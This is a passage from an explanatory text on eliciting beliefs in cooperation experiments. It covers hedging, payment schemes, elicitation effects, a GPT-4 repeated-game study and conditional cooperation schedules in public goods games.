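The difference in choices is borderline statistically significant, but the questionnaires provide strong evidence that many people hedged deliberately. Some who understood the hedge did not use it because they expected everyone else to. They assumed that the others would choose X and predict X, so they chose Y and predicted X. The payment for predictions changed how they played even though they were not hedging, so a researcher who looks only for hedgers would miss its effect on them.

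The way the experimenter presents the options also affects whether players hedge. When Blanco and colleagues added a safe option to the prediction task, many players took it and hedging almost disappeared, although hedging would have paid more.

These results are a reason to be careful with very simple payments in cooperation games. Suppose the example game adds a 3-point prize for correctly predicting the co-player's action. A cooperator who predicts cooperation gets 8 points if the prediction is right and 2 if it is wrong, while one who predicts defection gets 5 whatever the co-player does. This hedge is nearly as obvious as the one in the Copenhagen game, and much easier to see than the one in a table of quadratic scores.

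### Having a stake in the answer

A co-player's cooperation works like a bonus paid if the predicted event occurs. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, studied such bonuses with 301 people in Burkina Faso. Participants predicted dice rolls with calculable probabilities, so the researchers could compare each report with the correct probability. A perfect prediction earned 4,000 CFA francs, or about $9.

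Some groups also received a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened. They reported lower probabilities than a control group without a bonus, especially for likely events, and the larger bonus had the larger effect. The theory of risk aversion predicts this pattern, but with a larger shift. Other groups could bet up to 2,000 francs on each event. They bet heavily on likely events but reported lower probabilities for them than the control group did, so they seem to have used the prediction to insure the bet.

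These amounts were large by local standards, and Armantier and Treich caution that the results may not carry over to ordinary laboratory payments. That could explain why the London experiment found no effect. Armantier and Treich also suggest that players' stakes in a game may partly explain why they and outside observers predict it differently, as Palfrey and Wang found. If so, players' exposure to risk may bias their reports even when they are otherwise trying to be accurate.

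### Remedies and their limits

The standard remedy, used in the hedging-proof groups, is to pay for either the game or the prediction, chosen at random. A good prediction then cannot make up for a bad result in the game, because the player never receives both payments. Healy, Azrieli and Chambers prove in *Incentives in Experiments* that this gives players a reason to choose honestly in every task as long as they never choose a dominated gamble. This assumption means that a player who prefers one answer when the prediction is the only task still prefers it when the prediction is one of two tasks that might count. With no other assumption, random payment is essentially the only scheme that ensures this honesty.

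Some people violate the assumption. Even with random payment, four players in the Copenhagen groups above, and six in further versions of the experiment, deliberately chose a letter and predicted the same letter. They said they wanted to be right in one of the two tasks, which guaranteed a 50 percent chance of winning something. They would have done better on average by trusting their own judgement about the other player. Blanco and colleagues suggest that these people dislike unknown odds and were willing to accept lower average winnings in exchange for known ones. Random payment also doesn't address risk aversion within the prediction task, which needs a separate solution such as paying in chances of a prize.

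Another approach is to pay for a prediction about someone other than the player's own partner. The London experiment did this in part by asking about all nine others, and Armantier and Treich had used a separate partner for the prediction in an earlier auction experiment. This weakens the link between the two payments but does not remove it. Suppose a player is unsure how cooperative people are in general. If the partner defects, the others have probably defected too, so a pessimistic prediction about them still insures the player against the partner's defection. The approach also fails when the player knows something about the partner, such as their past moves, because a prediction about a stranger then does not measure what the player expects the partner to do.

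Many experimenters keep the prediction payment small so that it won't affect choices in the game, since a few cents of insurance will not make a risky move attractive. But people may still have reason to hedge in their predictions. For the square-root cooperator in the worked example, cutting the prediction payment to almost nothing lowers the best report from 0.54 to 0.49, because a small extra payment is worth more to someone with 2 points than to someone with 5. In practice, though, people may not bother to hedge for such small sums.

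Leaving the prediction unpaid removes the financial reason to hedge. In Burkina Faso, people who answered for a flat fee and had no defection to excuse gave less biased but noisier reports than people with real incentives.

### Questions that leave the choice alone

Even with random payment and no risk aversion, paying for a prediction can change the choice if the question depends on what the player does. Suppose the players in the example game move in sequence. A selfish first mover is certain that the second mover will answer defection with defection, but expects cooperation to be reciprocated only half the time. Cooperating earns 3.5 points on average and defecting earns 3, so this player should cooperate.

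Now the experimenter also offers up to 5 points, under the quadratic rule, for predicting how the second mover will respond to the player's move. After cooperating, the player can expect 3.75 points for the prediction. After defecting, the response is certain, so the prediction earns the full 5. The expected total is 8 points for defecting and 7.25 for cooperating. Paying for only one of the two tasks, chosen at random with equal probability, halves both totals, so defecting still pays better. The player therefore defects to make the co-player's response predictable, and the researcher mistakes this effect of the prediction task for unwillingness to cooperate.

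Pęski and Stewart (2026), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, work out which questions avoid this problem. They require a payment scheme under which an honest answer is the player's only best answer and the best choice in the main task stays the same, whatever the player believes. Let a be the player's action, θ the unknown facts (such as the co-player's strategy) and u(a, θ) the player's payoff. A question asks for the expected value of some quantity X(a, θ). The researcher can always pay for it without distortion if, apart from rescaling, X takes one of two forms:

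- X = d(θ), a quantity that does not depend on the player's own action, or
- X = u(a, θ) + d(θ), the player's own payoff plus such a quantity.

The question "What would the second mover do if you cooperated?" has the first form, provided every first mover answers it, including those who defect. Bellemare and colleagues avoided the problem the same way, by asking proposers about all eight possible offers. In a simultaneous prisoner's dilemma, the question "How likely is the co-player to cooperate?" also has this form.

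The question "How much do you expect to gain from your choice?" has the second form, but it is less useful in a cooperation game because the payoff in the formula has to include everything the player cares about. The researcher does not know how much the player values fairness or the co-player's earnings.

For other questions, whether a payment scheme works depends on the structure of the game. A question about how likely the player is to have contributed more than the others, for example, depends on the player's own contribution, and no payment scheme is guaranteed to work for it. Pęski and Stewart prove that in some large classes of problems, no payment scheme works for any question outside the two forms.

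Researchers can often avoid this problem by asking more questions. *How to Ask for Belief Statistics without Distortion?* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, 2026) proposes a "counterfactual scoring rule" that breaks a question that depends on the player's action into several that do not. Researchers can use it to obtain any single feature of a player's beliefs without distorting the player's choice, although each extra question takes time.

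If a question meets the condition, the instructions can also be simpler. The experimenter can truthfully tell players that they will do best by treating the game and the prediction separately. This extends to both tasks the short instructions that worked best for Danz and colleagues.

The theory assumes that a player's beliefs about the unknown facts stay the same whichever action the player takes. People who judge others by themselves may violate this assumption. If deciding to cooperate makes a player more confident that others will cooperate, no payment scheme can recover what the player expected before deciding.

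## Deciding when to ask, because asking can change play

Asking players for predictions can change how they play, even when the predictions are unpaid and give no opportunity for hedging. Someone who has just estimated the chance that a co-player will cooperate may think differently about their own move. Economists call this change in play an elicitation effect, and it is a problem because researchers usually want to explain how people behave when nobody asks them for predictions.

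### How a question can change a choice

Many people probably cooperate or defect without first estimating how likely the co-player is to cooperate. Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, suggest that players may be aware only of an inclination towards one action, so a player who has to state a belief must construct an estimate. This requires looking at the game from the co-player's position. In the example game, the player may then notice for the first time that the co-player earns 7 points by defecting against a cooperator and only 5 by cooperating.

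How asking affects a player's choice depends on the player's preferences. Suppose the inequity-averse player with a threshold of 0.8 would have cooperated out of a vague optimism equivalent to a 0.9 belief that the co-player will cooperate. After thinking about the co-player's temptation, this player lowers the estimate to 0.6, below the threshold, and defects. A selfish player who would have cooperated without much thought may realise that defecting pays better whatever the co-player does. But the same pessimistic thought makes the altruist with a weight of 0.5 cooperate.

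Players may also want to look consistent. Someone who tells the experimenter that the co-player will almost certainly cooperate, and then defects, appears to be exploiting the co-player deliberately. A player who wants to avoid that impression might cooperate instead. Choices would then follow stated beliefs more closely than if nobody had asked about beliefs.

### Conflicting results in cooperation games

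Croson reported in 2000 that asking players to predict what others would do made them contribute less to a public good and cooperate less in a prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, players only had to say which action the other player would probably choose, and they earned nothing for being right, so hedging cannot explain the drop in cooperation.

Wilcox and Feltovich (2000), in *Thinking Like a Game Theorist*, describe a similar public goods experiment in which contributions did not fall when players were asked about their beliefs. They found small differences between the two designs, none of which fully explained the different results. Guerra and Zizzo, cited in the survey by Schlag and colleagues, found that asking had no effect in a trust game.

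By contrast, Gächter and Renner compared repeated public goods games with no predictions, unpaid predictions and paid predictions, and found that contributions tended to be highest when players were paid to predict. However, Schlag and colleagues consider the study's statistical evidence weak.

An effect in either direction would mislead a researcher who wants to separate pessimism from unwillingness. Suppose 60 percent of players would normally cooperate, but only 45 percent do so after making a prediction. Of every 100 players, 55 now defect, 15 of them because of the question. If those 15 became pessimistic while answering it, their stated beliefs will explain their defections, and the researcher will overestimate how much pessimism reduces cooperation in ordinary play.

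### A matching game designed to detect the effect

Rutström and Wilcox suspected that some earlier experiments had been too small or had used unsuitable games. They therefore ran computer simulations to choose a game, a number of rounds and a sample size that would give them a good chance of detecting a change. They settled on a game of pure conflict, in which the column player wants to avoid the outcomes that the row player wants:

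| | Column player chooses left | Column player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player chooses up** | Row 19, column 0 | Row 0, column 1 |
| **Row player chooses down** | Row 0, column 1 | Row 1, column 0 |

Each point was worth 20 cents, so the row player could win $3.80 in a single round. The 264 University of South Carolina students each played 36 rounds with the same partner. In 40 pairs, nobody made predictions. In 46 pairs, both players made an unpaid guess about their partner's action before each round. In another 46, they stated a probability and could earn up to 10 cents for it under the quadratic rule.

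Only the paid probability question changed play significantly from that of pairs who made no predictions, and only among row players. To find out why, Rutström and Wilcox used a learning model to estimate players' beliefs from their choices, known as inferred beliefs.

| Group | Row players' inferred belief that the column player would start with left | Column players who did |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 89% | 40% |
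| Unpaid guess | 62% | 22% |
| Paid probability | 45% | 35% |

Row players who had to state probabilities seem to have started with a much more realistic view of their partners. Those who made no predictions needed roughly 20 rounds to catch up. By the last 12 rounds, the inferred beliefs of all three groups were about equally accurate.

The 89 percent figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 29 percentage points, and it depends on the model. If p is the probability of left, up earns 19p on average in that round and down earns 1 − p, so up is better whenever p is above 5 percent. Both 45 and 89 percent are far above that, so distinguishing between them requires the model's assumption that players choose the better action more reliably when its advantage is larger. The evidence that play changed is stronger, because a simple comparison of how often row players chose up also detected the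 change.

### Can the results be reconciled?

Rutström and Wilcox propose that making predictions changes play when a player's first impulse conflicts with what they would do after reflection. The chance of winning 19 points attracts row players to "up" before they consider whether the column player will make the move that yields it. Column players can win only one point whichever move they choose, so they have no comparable impulse. Croson's prisoner's dilemma involves a similar conflict, between the appeal of mutual cooperation and the temptation to defect. Nyarko and Schotter's matching game lacked such a strong asymmetry, and paid predictions had no significant effect on play.

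This explanation fits those three experiments, but Rutström and Wilcox came up with it after seeing the results. It doesn't explain why Wilcox and Feltovich found no effect in a game so similar to Croson's.

The effect of asking may also depend on experience. An unpaid guess changed play in Croson's prisoner's dilemma, which people played once, but not in the 36-round matching game. Perhaps players in a long game learn about their partner anyway, so a prediction question adds less. If so, elicitation effects should be largest in one-shot games and early rounds. This account does not explain the rise in contributions in Gächter and Renner's repeated game.

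The mix of preferences among players could explain why asking about beliefs raises cooperation in some experiments and lowers it in others. Schlag and colleagues point out that a better understanding of a public goods game should lead selfish players to contribute less and altruistic players to contribute more. They also report that Hoffmann found, in a variety of games, that people chose dominated actions less often when they stated beliefs at the same time. A dominated action earns less than an alternative whatever the other player does. Cooperation is dominated in a prisoner's dilemma if only money counts, so Hoffmann's result fits the drop in cooperation that Croson found. Better understanding could explain the rise in contributions that Gächter and Renner found only if most of their participants were conditional cooperators.

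These findings don't allow a researcher to predict how asking about beliefs will affect play in a new game. Some of the studies that found no effect may have missed a real one, and no experiment has varied the game, the payment and the participants' preferences together.

### Making GPT-4 predict first

Asking for predictions can change a language model's play too. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model that newer models have long since surpassed. It played the Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game in which two players earn points only if they choose the same option. One option gives 10 points to the first player and 7 to the second, and the other reverses these amounts.

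GPT-4 played ten rounds with a simple program that alternated between the options, as human players often learn to do. GPT-4 chose its preferred option every time, so the two coordinated in only half of the rounds. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the program's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from round 5 onwards. When they presented the same history as a game between two other players, it predicted correctly from round 3. GPT-4 could therefore predict its partner's moves, but it did not use this ability when choosing its own.

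The researchers then told GPT-4 to predict its partner's move first and to choose in light of that prediction. GPT-4 began to alternate from round 5, and coordination rose from 50 to 80 percent. With a program that always chose its own favourite option, coordination rose from 60 to 90 percent. If Akata and colleagues had tested GPT-4 only with this instruction, they would have seen it act on its predictions fairly well and missed that it otherwise ignored them.

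The change also affected games with people. Akata and colleagues had 195 participants play the Battle of the Sexes and a prisoner's dilemma against either ordinary GPT-4 or the version that predicted first. Players coordinated more often with the version that predicted first, and mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also increased, though by less. This is the opposite direction from Croson's result, although mutual cooperation also depends on how the human partners responded.

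The experiment does not show that prediction itself made the difference. Ordinary GPT-4 had to answer with a single token (a word or part of one), which left it no room to reason in writing. The predict-first instructions also asked it to consider possible actions and their outcomes, so any written reasoning about the game might have helped. The results against the programs also come from short games, at a setting that makes the model's answers nearly identical each time, and 80 percent means eight of ten rounds. Newer models often reason before they answer and may think about the co-player without being told to, so an explicit question might change their play less, but researchers would have to test this for each model.

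### Before, after or separately

Asking players about their beliefs after they choose keeps the question from influencing the choice, at least in a one-shot game where players do not know that the question is coming. In a repeated game, this works only for the first round, because a question asked after round 1 can influence choices in round 2.

The drawback of asking after the choice is that the choice can influence the stated belief. Bauer and Wolff (2018), in *Biases in Beliefs*, found that the type of influence depends on whom the question is about. Players asked to predict their own opponent's move tended to report beliefs that justified what they had just done, while players asked to predict the behaviour of other participants tended to assume that others were like themselves (projection or consensus bias).

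Bauer and Wolff could separate these biases because the biases shift reported beliefs in opposite directions when a player wants to choose something different from the opponent. In a cooperation game, they usually shift reported beliefs in the same direction. A defector who wants an excuse will report that the co-player was likely to defect, and so will a defector who assumes that everyone thinks alike. Unwilling players therefore look pessimistic about their co-players, however the researcher words the question.

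Bauer and Wolff therefore recommend asking about the player's own opponent before the choice, or possibly at the same time. They doubt that this makes people much more strategic. When they asked first, 57 percent of choices were best responses, meaning they had the highest expected payoff given the player's stated belief. When they asked afterwards, 50 to 72 percent were, depending on the wording. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker also varied the order, in games with three actions per player, and found no substantial difference. But neither study used a cooperation game, and a similar rate of best responses does not rule out a change in how many people cooperate.

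When the belief question comes first, its wording can also affect play. In another of Bauer and Wolff's experiments, people played the same game differently depending on whether the description focused on their opponent or on the whole group of players. A question about "the other participants" might have a similar effect on the choice that follows.

Researchers can also collect predictions and choices on different days, without telling players any results in between. This weakens the influence of one task on the other, but people may remember what they did or change their minds, and some will not come back.

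The researcher can also randomly assign some people only to play and others only to predict, so that neither task affects the other. The researcher can then learn whether people are too pessimistic on average, but not whether the pessimists are the ones who defect. People who only predict may also think like observers rather than players. Palfrey and Wang's observers made less extreme predictions than players did, and GPT-4 recognised its partner's pattern two rounds earlier when observing than when playing. With language models, a researcher can ask the same model for its prediction and its choice in separate conversations.

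| When to ask | Remaining bias | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Before the choice | The question may change the choice | Linking each player's belief to their choice |
| After the choice | Players may justify their choice or project it onto others | One-shot games where undisturbed play matters most |
| In a separate session | Memory, changes of mind and dropouts | Studies that can bring the same people back |
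| From a separate sample | Predictors may think like observers, and no individual links are possible | Comparing average expectations with average behaviour |

An advantage of asking for predictions before the choice is that researchers can measure how much the question changes play, by comparing players who were asked with players who weren't. They have no similar baseline for beliefs, because they can't observe what players believe without asking them or making assumptions about how they choose. Comparing predictions made before and after the choice shows whether they differ, but not which are closer to what players believed when they chose.

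### A control group without predictions

Schlag and colleagues advise testing for an elicitation effect whenever a researcher designs a new game or recruits from a new population. For a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the test works like this:

1. Assign players at random, within the same sessions, to a group that predicts before choosing or a group that only chooses.
2. Give both groups the same instructions, payoffs and practice questions, and do not mention predictions to the control group.
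3. Match players only with others from their own group, and tell them nothing about results until everyone has finished.
4. Compare the cooperation rates and report the range of differences that the data cannot rule out.

The control group has to be large. If half of the players cooperate without the question, a study needs about 390 players per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop to 40 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. With 40 players per group, the test reliably detects only drops of about 30 percentage points or more, so finding no significant difference in a sample of that size is weak evidence that asking has no effect.

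In a repeated game, players react to one another, so their choices are not independent. The researcher should then compare averages for whole groups of interacting players, which means recruiting even more people. Rutström and Wilcox kept each pair together for all 36 rounds and counted each row player's whole series of choices as one observation.

Researchers can add a third group that makes unpaid predictions to test whether the question or the payment changes play. For language models, it is more useful to add a group that writes about the game at similar length without predicting the co-player's move. Without that group, researchers cannot tell whether the prediction changed the model's choice or any reasoning would have.

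If the study compares two conditions, such as play with and without communication, each needs a control group that isn't asked about its beliefs. If the question lowers cooperation by 10 percentage points in both conditions, the comparison is still sound, although both cooperation rates are too low. But if players who can talk to each other already think about their partner's intentions, the question may lower cooperation only among those who can't. The researcher would then overestimate how much communication raises cooperation.

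## Measuring willingness to cooperate at each level of expected cooperation

Suppose a player in a public goods game expects the others to contribute 10 tokens each, and contributes 4. The stated belief shows that the player isn't extremely pessimistic about the others, but it doesn't show whether the player would give more if they gave 20, or would give 4 whatever they did. To separate belief from preference, a researcher also has to measure how much the player would contribute at each level of contribution by the others.

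### The contribution schedule

The strategy method, which Selten introduced in 1967, asks players what they would do in every situation that could arise, instead of recording only what they do in the one that does. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, adapted it to a public goods game with groups of four, 20 tokens per player and a marginal return of 0.4. Their 44 participants, students in Zurich, first had to answer ten questions about the payoffs correctly. The experiment then went as follows:

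1. Each player chose an "unconditional" contribution without knowing what the others would give.
2. Each player filled in a table with 21 rows, one for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens. In each row they entered what they would contribute if the others gave that average.
3. A four-sided die picked one member of each group. The other three contributed their unconditional amounts.
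4. The computer averaged those three amounts, rounded the result and looked up the matching row in the fourth player's table. That entry became the fourth player's contribution.

Suppose the first three players contribute 4, 6 and 8 tokens. Their average is 6, and the fourth player has entered 5 in that row, so the pot holds 23 tokens. The fourth player earns 20 − 5 + 0.4 × 23 = 24.2 tokens. This player's unconditional contribution, say 10, has no effect.

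Players did not know in advance whom the die would pick, so they had a reason to take both decisions seriously. The completed table is the player's contribution schedule. Each row fixes what the others give, so the player's expectations cannot influence the entry. A selfish player should enter zero in all 21 rows. Players also knew they would play only once, which removed any reason to build a reputation.

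| Type | Pattern in the schedule | Participants | Average unconditional contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | Rises with the others' average | 22 (50%) | 8.4 |
| Free riders | Zero in every row | 13 (30%) | 2.0 |
| Hump-shaped | Rises until the others average about 10, then falls | 6 (14%) | 9.0 |
| Other | Flat or no clear pattern | 3 (7%) | 12.7 |

Most of the conditional cooperators were willing to give somewhat less than the other group members gave on average. Only four matched that average exactly in every row, and only 12 percent of the conditional cooperators' entries were above it. Fischbacher and colleagues call this a self-serving bias.

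The free riders' unconditional contributions are puzzling, since people who enter zero in every row should also give zero when they don't know what the others will do. Fischbacher and colleagues point out that a selfish player might contribute to draw a larger contribution from the fourth player. This is unlikely, because an extra token costs its owner 0.6 tokens after the return from the pot and raises the three players' average contribution by a third of a token. If the fourth player matches that increase fully, the owner gets back only about 0.13 tokens more. Some of these 13 people probably made a mistake in one of the two tasks, or felt differently about giving when they had no row to look at.

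### A schedule with two entries

In a prisoner's dilemma, the schedule has only two entries. Eichenseer and Moser, in *Conditional cooperation* (2023), had second movers in a sequential version decide what to do if the first mover cooperated and if the first mover defected. There are four possible pairs of answers, and each of the four players discussed earlier for the example game gives a different pair.

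| If the co-player cooperates | If the co-player defects | Type | Player in the example game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Defect | Conditional cooperator | Inequity-averse, 0.6 on both parameters |
| Defect | Defect | Free rider | Selfish |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | Altruist | Altruist, weight 0.8 |
| Defect | Cooperate | Mismatcher | Altruist, weight 0.5 |

The two entries therefore distinguish players whom a single choice and belief could not. But they describe behaviour only when the player is certain what the co-player will do, and they do not reveal the cooperation threshold. A player with a threshold of 0.8 and one with a threshold of 0.95 fill in the same schedule, but if both believe the co-player will cooperate with probability 0.9, only the first cooperates. To find the threshold, a researcher also has to ask for choices at intermediate probabilities, for instance by drawing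 the co-player at random from ten earlier participants of whom six, seven, eight or nine cooperated.

Eichenseer and Moser also had the same people fill in a public goods schedule. Conditional cooperators in one game tended to be conditional cooperators in the other, but selfish players were less consistent across the two games.

### Reading a prediction off the schedule

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, combined schedules with stated beliefs. Their 140 participants in Zurich filled in a schedule in one part of the experiment. In the other part, they played the same game ten times and stated in every round how much they expected the other three group members to contribute on average. The computer reshuffled the groups after each round, so each round was close to a one-shot game. Three sessions began with the schedule and three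 with the ten rounds.

The payment for predictions was small, to discourage hedging. Players earned three points for an exact prediction, two if they were off by one token and one if they were off by two.

If a(x) is a player's entry in the row where the others average x, and b is the player's belief in a given round, the predicted contribution is a(b). The researchers calculated it for every player in every round and compared it with what the player gave. Across all 1,400 decisions, the best-fitting line was

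contribution = −0.47 + 0.24 × predicted contribution + 0.67 × belief.

If players had followed their schedules, the weight on the predicted contribution would have been 1 and the weight on belief 0. The weight on the predicted contribution was low partly because 10 percent of participants had schedules that fitted no type. Without these participants, the weights were 0.44 on the predicted contribution and 0.55 on belief.

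These two weights add up to almost exactly 1, so actual contributions were about halfway between what the player's own schedule implied and what a perfect conditional cooperator would give, which is exactly what they expect from others. Most schedules are below that level, so people were more cooperative in the ten rounds than their schedules implied, especially early on. The weight on the schedule rose from 0.39 in the first five rounds to 0.61 in the last five.

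Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that some players gave extra at first to keep expectations high in the session as a whole. This would explain why the schedule mattered more towards the end. The weight on belief may also be too large if players guess others' contributions from their own, a possibility that needs separate tests.

The pattern also appears when people play only once, so investment in later cooperation cannot be the whole explanation. In *Using the Strategy Method and Elicited Beliefs to Explain Group Size*, Gächter and Marino Fages (2023) ran the two parts online with 936 young adults, using a single game instead of the ten rounds. Among those who used the original procedure, the weights were 0.56 on the predicted contribution and 0.41 on belief.

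### One player's numbers

Suppose a player's schedule sets the contribution at 60 percent of the others' average in every row. The player says they expect the others to contribute 10 tokens on average, so the predicted contribution is 6, but the player contributes 4.

By the player's own account, the difference between 10 and 6 is unwillingness to match the others fully. The missing 2 tokens are something else. They are not pessimism about the stated average, because the prediction already takes that belief into account, and they go beyond the unwillingness in the schedule. There are several possible reasons for them:

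- The player really expected less than they stated. With the same schedule, a belief of 6.7 tokens would lead to a contribution of 4.
- The player was less generous in the game than in the table, and in practice gives 40 percent.
- The player made a mistake, or was thinking about something that the average leaves out.

A single round cannot distinguish these explanations, but later rounds may help. Suppose the stated belief falls to 5. If the player always overstates their belief by the same amount, they will still contribute 2 tokens less than the schedule predicts. If the player actually gives 40 percent of their stated belief, the gap will shrink to 1 token, because the schedule predicts 3 and the player gives 2.

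A shortfall is also unusual. Fischbacher and Gächter's estimates, excluding the unclassifiable participants, imply that a typical player with this schedule and belief would contribute about 7.8 tokens, nearly 2 more than predicted rather than 2 less. A researcher who found many such players should suspect the belief question or the instructions before concluding that people are secretly selfish.

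### Why contributions decline

Average contributions started at about 8 tokens and fell over the ten rounds in all six sessions, as they do in most public goods experiments. Players' beliefs about what others would contribute fell too. Contributions might have fallen because players grew more pessimistic about others, or because they were unwilling to give as much as they expected others to give.

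To find out, Fischbacher and Gächter first estimated how beliefs changed from one round to the next:

new belief = 0.12 + 0.57 × old belief + 0.42 × others' last contribution.

The two weights add up to nearly 1, so a player's belief hardly moves if the others keep giving what the player expected. Pessimism therefore does not grow by itself. The researchers then simulated the ten rounds under different assumptions, starting from the real contributions and beliefs in round 1.

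| How simulated players contribute | How they form beliefs | What happens to contributions |
|---|---|---|
| They match their belief exactly | They expect last round's average | Stay at about 8 tokens |
| They match their belief exactly | They update as real players did | Stay about the same |
| They use the real schedules | They expect last round's average | Fall much faster than in the experiment |
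| They use the real schedules | They update as real players did | Fall about as fast as in the experiment |

Realistic contribution schedules caused contributions to decline under both assumptions about beliefs, but realistic beliefs did not cause a decline when players fully matched what they expected others to contribute. Because real players update their beliefs slowly, realistic beliefs even delayed the decline. Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that contributions fall because people match each other imperfectly, and that beliefs then fall in response.

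Contributions can fall even without free riders. In another simulation, every player followed the average schedule, contributing 0.956 tokens plus 42.5 percent of the others' average contribution. If players expect the others to repeat their last contributions, contributions fall from 8 tokens to 4.4, then 2.8, then 2.1, and level off near 1.7. With the real mix of schedules, they keep falling in the last rounds, as they did in the experiment.

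The researchers estimated the rules for beliefs and contributions from the same ten rounds they then simulated, so the close fit in the bottom row of the table is weaker evidence than the contrast between full and partial matching.

Partial matching also changes how to interpret a defection late in a game. A player who expects nothing from others in round 10 and gives nothing has good reason to be pessimistic, but that pessimism originally comes from a moderate unwillingness to cooperate shared by most of the group. Reassuring everyone would raise contributions for a while, and then partial matching would bring them down again.

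### How far the schedules hold up

*Conditional Cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) collected 17 replications of the original experiment, with more than 7,000 individual observations. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern, free riding was frequent, and very few people gave the same nonzero amount whatever the others did.

The exact shares vary much more across studies. Three further studies that used schedules show the range: the online experiment by Gächter and Marino Fages, a laboratory study by Ackermann and Murphy (2019), *Explaining Cooperative Behavior in Public Goods Games*, and an Australian study by Cheung (2012), *New Insights into Conditional Cooperation and Punishment from a Strategy Method Experiment*.

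| Study | Participants | Conditional cooperators | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischbacher and colleagues | 44 | 50% | 30% |
| Fischbacher and Gächter | 140 | 55% | 23% |
| Cheung | 123 | 33% | 50% |
| Ackermann and Murphy | 128 | 78% | 14% |
| Gächter and Marino Fages | 936 | 81% | 5% |

Some of this variation comes from definitions. Thöni and Volk found that the replications did not all classify schedules by the same criteria, and they proposed stricter ones. Cheung counted people as conditional cooperators only if their entries never fell as the others' equal contributions rose, while Fischbacher and colleagues allowed small decreases. But definitions cannot explain why the share of free riders ranges from 5 to 50 percent, because free riders are easy to identify. Researchers who want to know how many of their players are unwilling to cooperate therefore have to measure those players'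 schedules rather than rely on the share from another sample.

Schedules predict people's ordinary choices. In *The behavioral validity of the strategy method in public good experiments*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Quercia (2012) had the same people fill in schedules and play directly. Those with conditionally cooperative schedules also cooperated conditionally in direct play, and free riders contributed less than everyone else. The schedules in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment were similar whether people filled them in before or after the ten rounds.

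The description of the game matters more. Gächter and Marino Fages cite experiments in which more people were conditional cooperators when the group had to create a public good than when it had to maintain an existing one. Researchers should therefore elicit the schedule in the same version of the game as the choice they want to explain.

About half of participants fill in conditionally cooperative schedules even when they play with computers and nobody benefits from their contributions. Critics therefore argue that some schedules reflect confusion about the payoffs. But when Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022) varied the payoffs, strong conditional cooperators, a quarter of their participants, matched others' contributions only when this raised the group's total earnings, which confused people would be unlikely to do.

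### Larger groups and higher returns

With the die, each player's schedule counts with a probability of one in n in a group of n, so in a group of 30 the schedule is almost hypothetical. Gächter and Marino Fages therefore tested a version in which the probability is one half, whatever the size of the group. The drawback is that the computer calculates a separate pot for each player, so the members of a group no longer share one public good.

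The new version hardly changed the mix of types in groups of 3, 9 or 30, so the original procedure seems to work even when incentives are weak. But schedules from the new version predicted contributions somewhat better, particularly in groups of nine.

The same experiment measured schedules and beliefs separately, so the researchers could examine why higher returns raise contributions. Doubling the marginal return from 0.4 to 0.8 in groups of three raised contributions by about 1 token out of 10. Stated beliefs about others' contributions rose by 0.6 tokens, and the mix of types stayed much the same. Gächter and Marino Fages conclude that higher returns make people cooperate more mainly because they expect others to contribute more.

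Their own data suggest that higher returns may also increase willingness to cooperate a little. Under the original procedure, the average entry in the schedules rose by about half a token with higher returns in groups of three, and it also rose in their second study. Under the new version, it did not rise in either study, so the difference may be a product of the procedure.

### When the average hides a free rider

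In a standard schedule, players respond only to the others' average contribution. An average of 10 tokens can mean that all three co-players give 10, or that one gives nothing and the other two give 15 each, and players may not see these cases as equivalent.

With four players and 21 possible contributions, there are 9,261 combinations of what the others might give, far too many to ask about. Cheung reduced this to ten distinct combinations by using groups of three and only four possible contributions (0, 2, 4 or 6 points), and 123 participants stated a contribution for each combination.

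Conditional cooperators gave 0.83 points more for each additional point in the others' average contribution, and 0.14 points less for each point of difference between the two others' contributions. If the others contribute 2 and 6 instead of 4 and 4, the average stays the same but the typical conditional cooperator gives about half a point less. Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion predicts a larger drop, because a player who is averse enough to earning more than the others should match the lower contributor and ignore the higher one. The conditional cooperators responded to both contributions, but about twice as strongly to the lower one.

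This is one possible explanation for the missing 2 tokens in the worked example. A player who expects an average of 10 because they foresee a free rider among generous contributors may give less than the 6 tokens in the schedule without any error or dishonesty.

Uncertainty causes a similar problem. Suppose a player with a hump-shaped schedule would give 10 tokens if the others averaged 10, but nothing if they averaged 0 or 20. If this player thinks the average will be either 0 or 20, with equal probability, the mean belief and the predicted contribution are both 10, although the player would give nothing in either case. Asking for the full distribution of beliefs would reveal this. For players whose schedules are close to a straight line, the mean is usually good enough.

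### Measuring concern for others outside the game

Schedules come from the same game as the choices they explain, so a misunderstanding of the game would affect both. Ackermann and Murphy added a measure from outside the game. Participants first made six choices about how to divide money between themselves and a stranger who could not respond. From these choices, the researchers calculated how much weight each person put on someone else's earnings, which psychologists call social value orientation. Participants then played a one-shot public goods game, next stated their beliefs, and finally filled in a schedule.

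| Measure | Correlation with the one-shot contribution |
|---|---|
| Stated belief | 0.75 |
| Schedule entry at the stated belief | 0.67 |
| Social value orientation | 0.32 |

Social value orientation helped predict contributions even after the researchers controlled for beliefs and schedules, so it measures something somewhat different from a schedule. Four of the 18 free riders showed high concern for others on this measure. Among people with little concern for others, the most common type was the conditional cooperator who gives less than their co-players do, not the free rider.

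On average, people contributed 1.8 tokens more than their schedules implied, even though they filled in the schedules minutes later and could easily have made them consistent. Ackermann and Murphy suggest that people may be more cooperative in a live decision than when filling in a table that looks hypothetical. They also consider a wish to look good or to signal cooperation, but neither motive fits an anonymous one-shot game well. Whatever the reason, a researcher who takes the schedules literally will underestimate willingness to cooperate.

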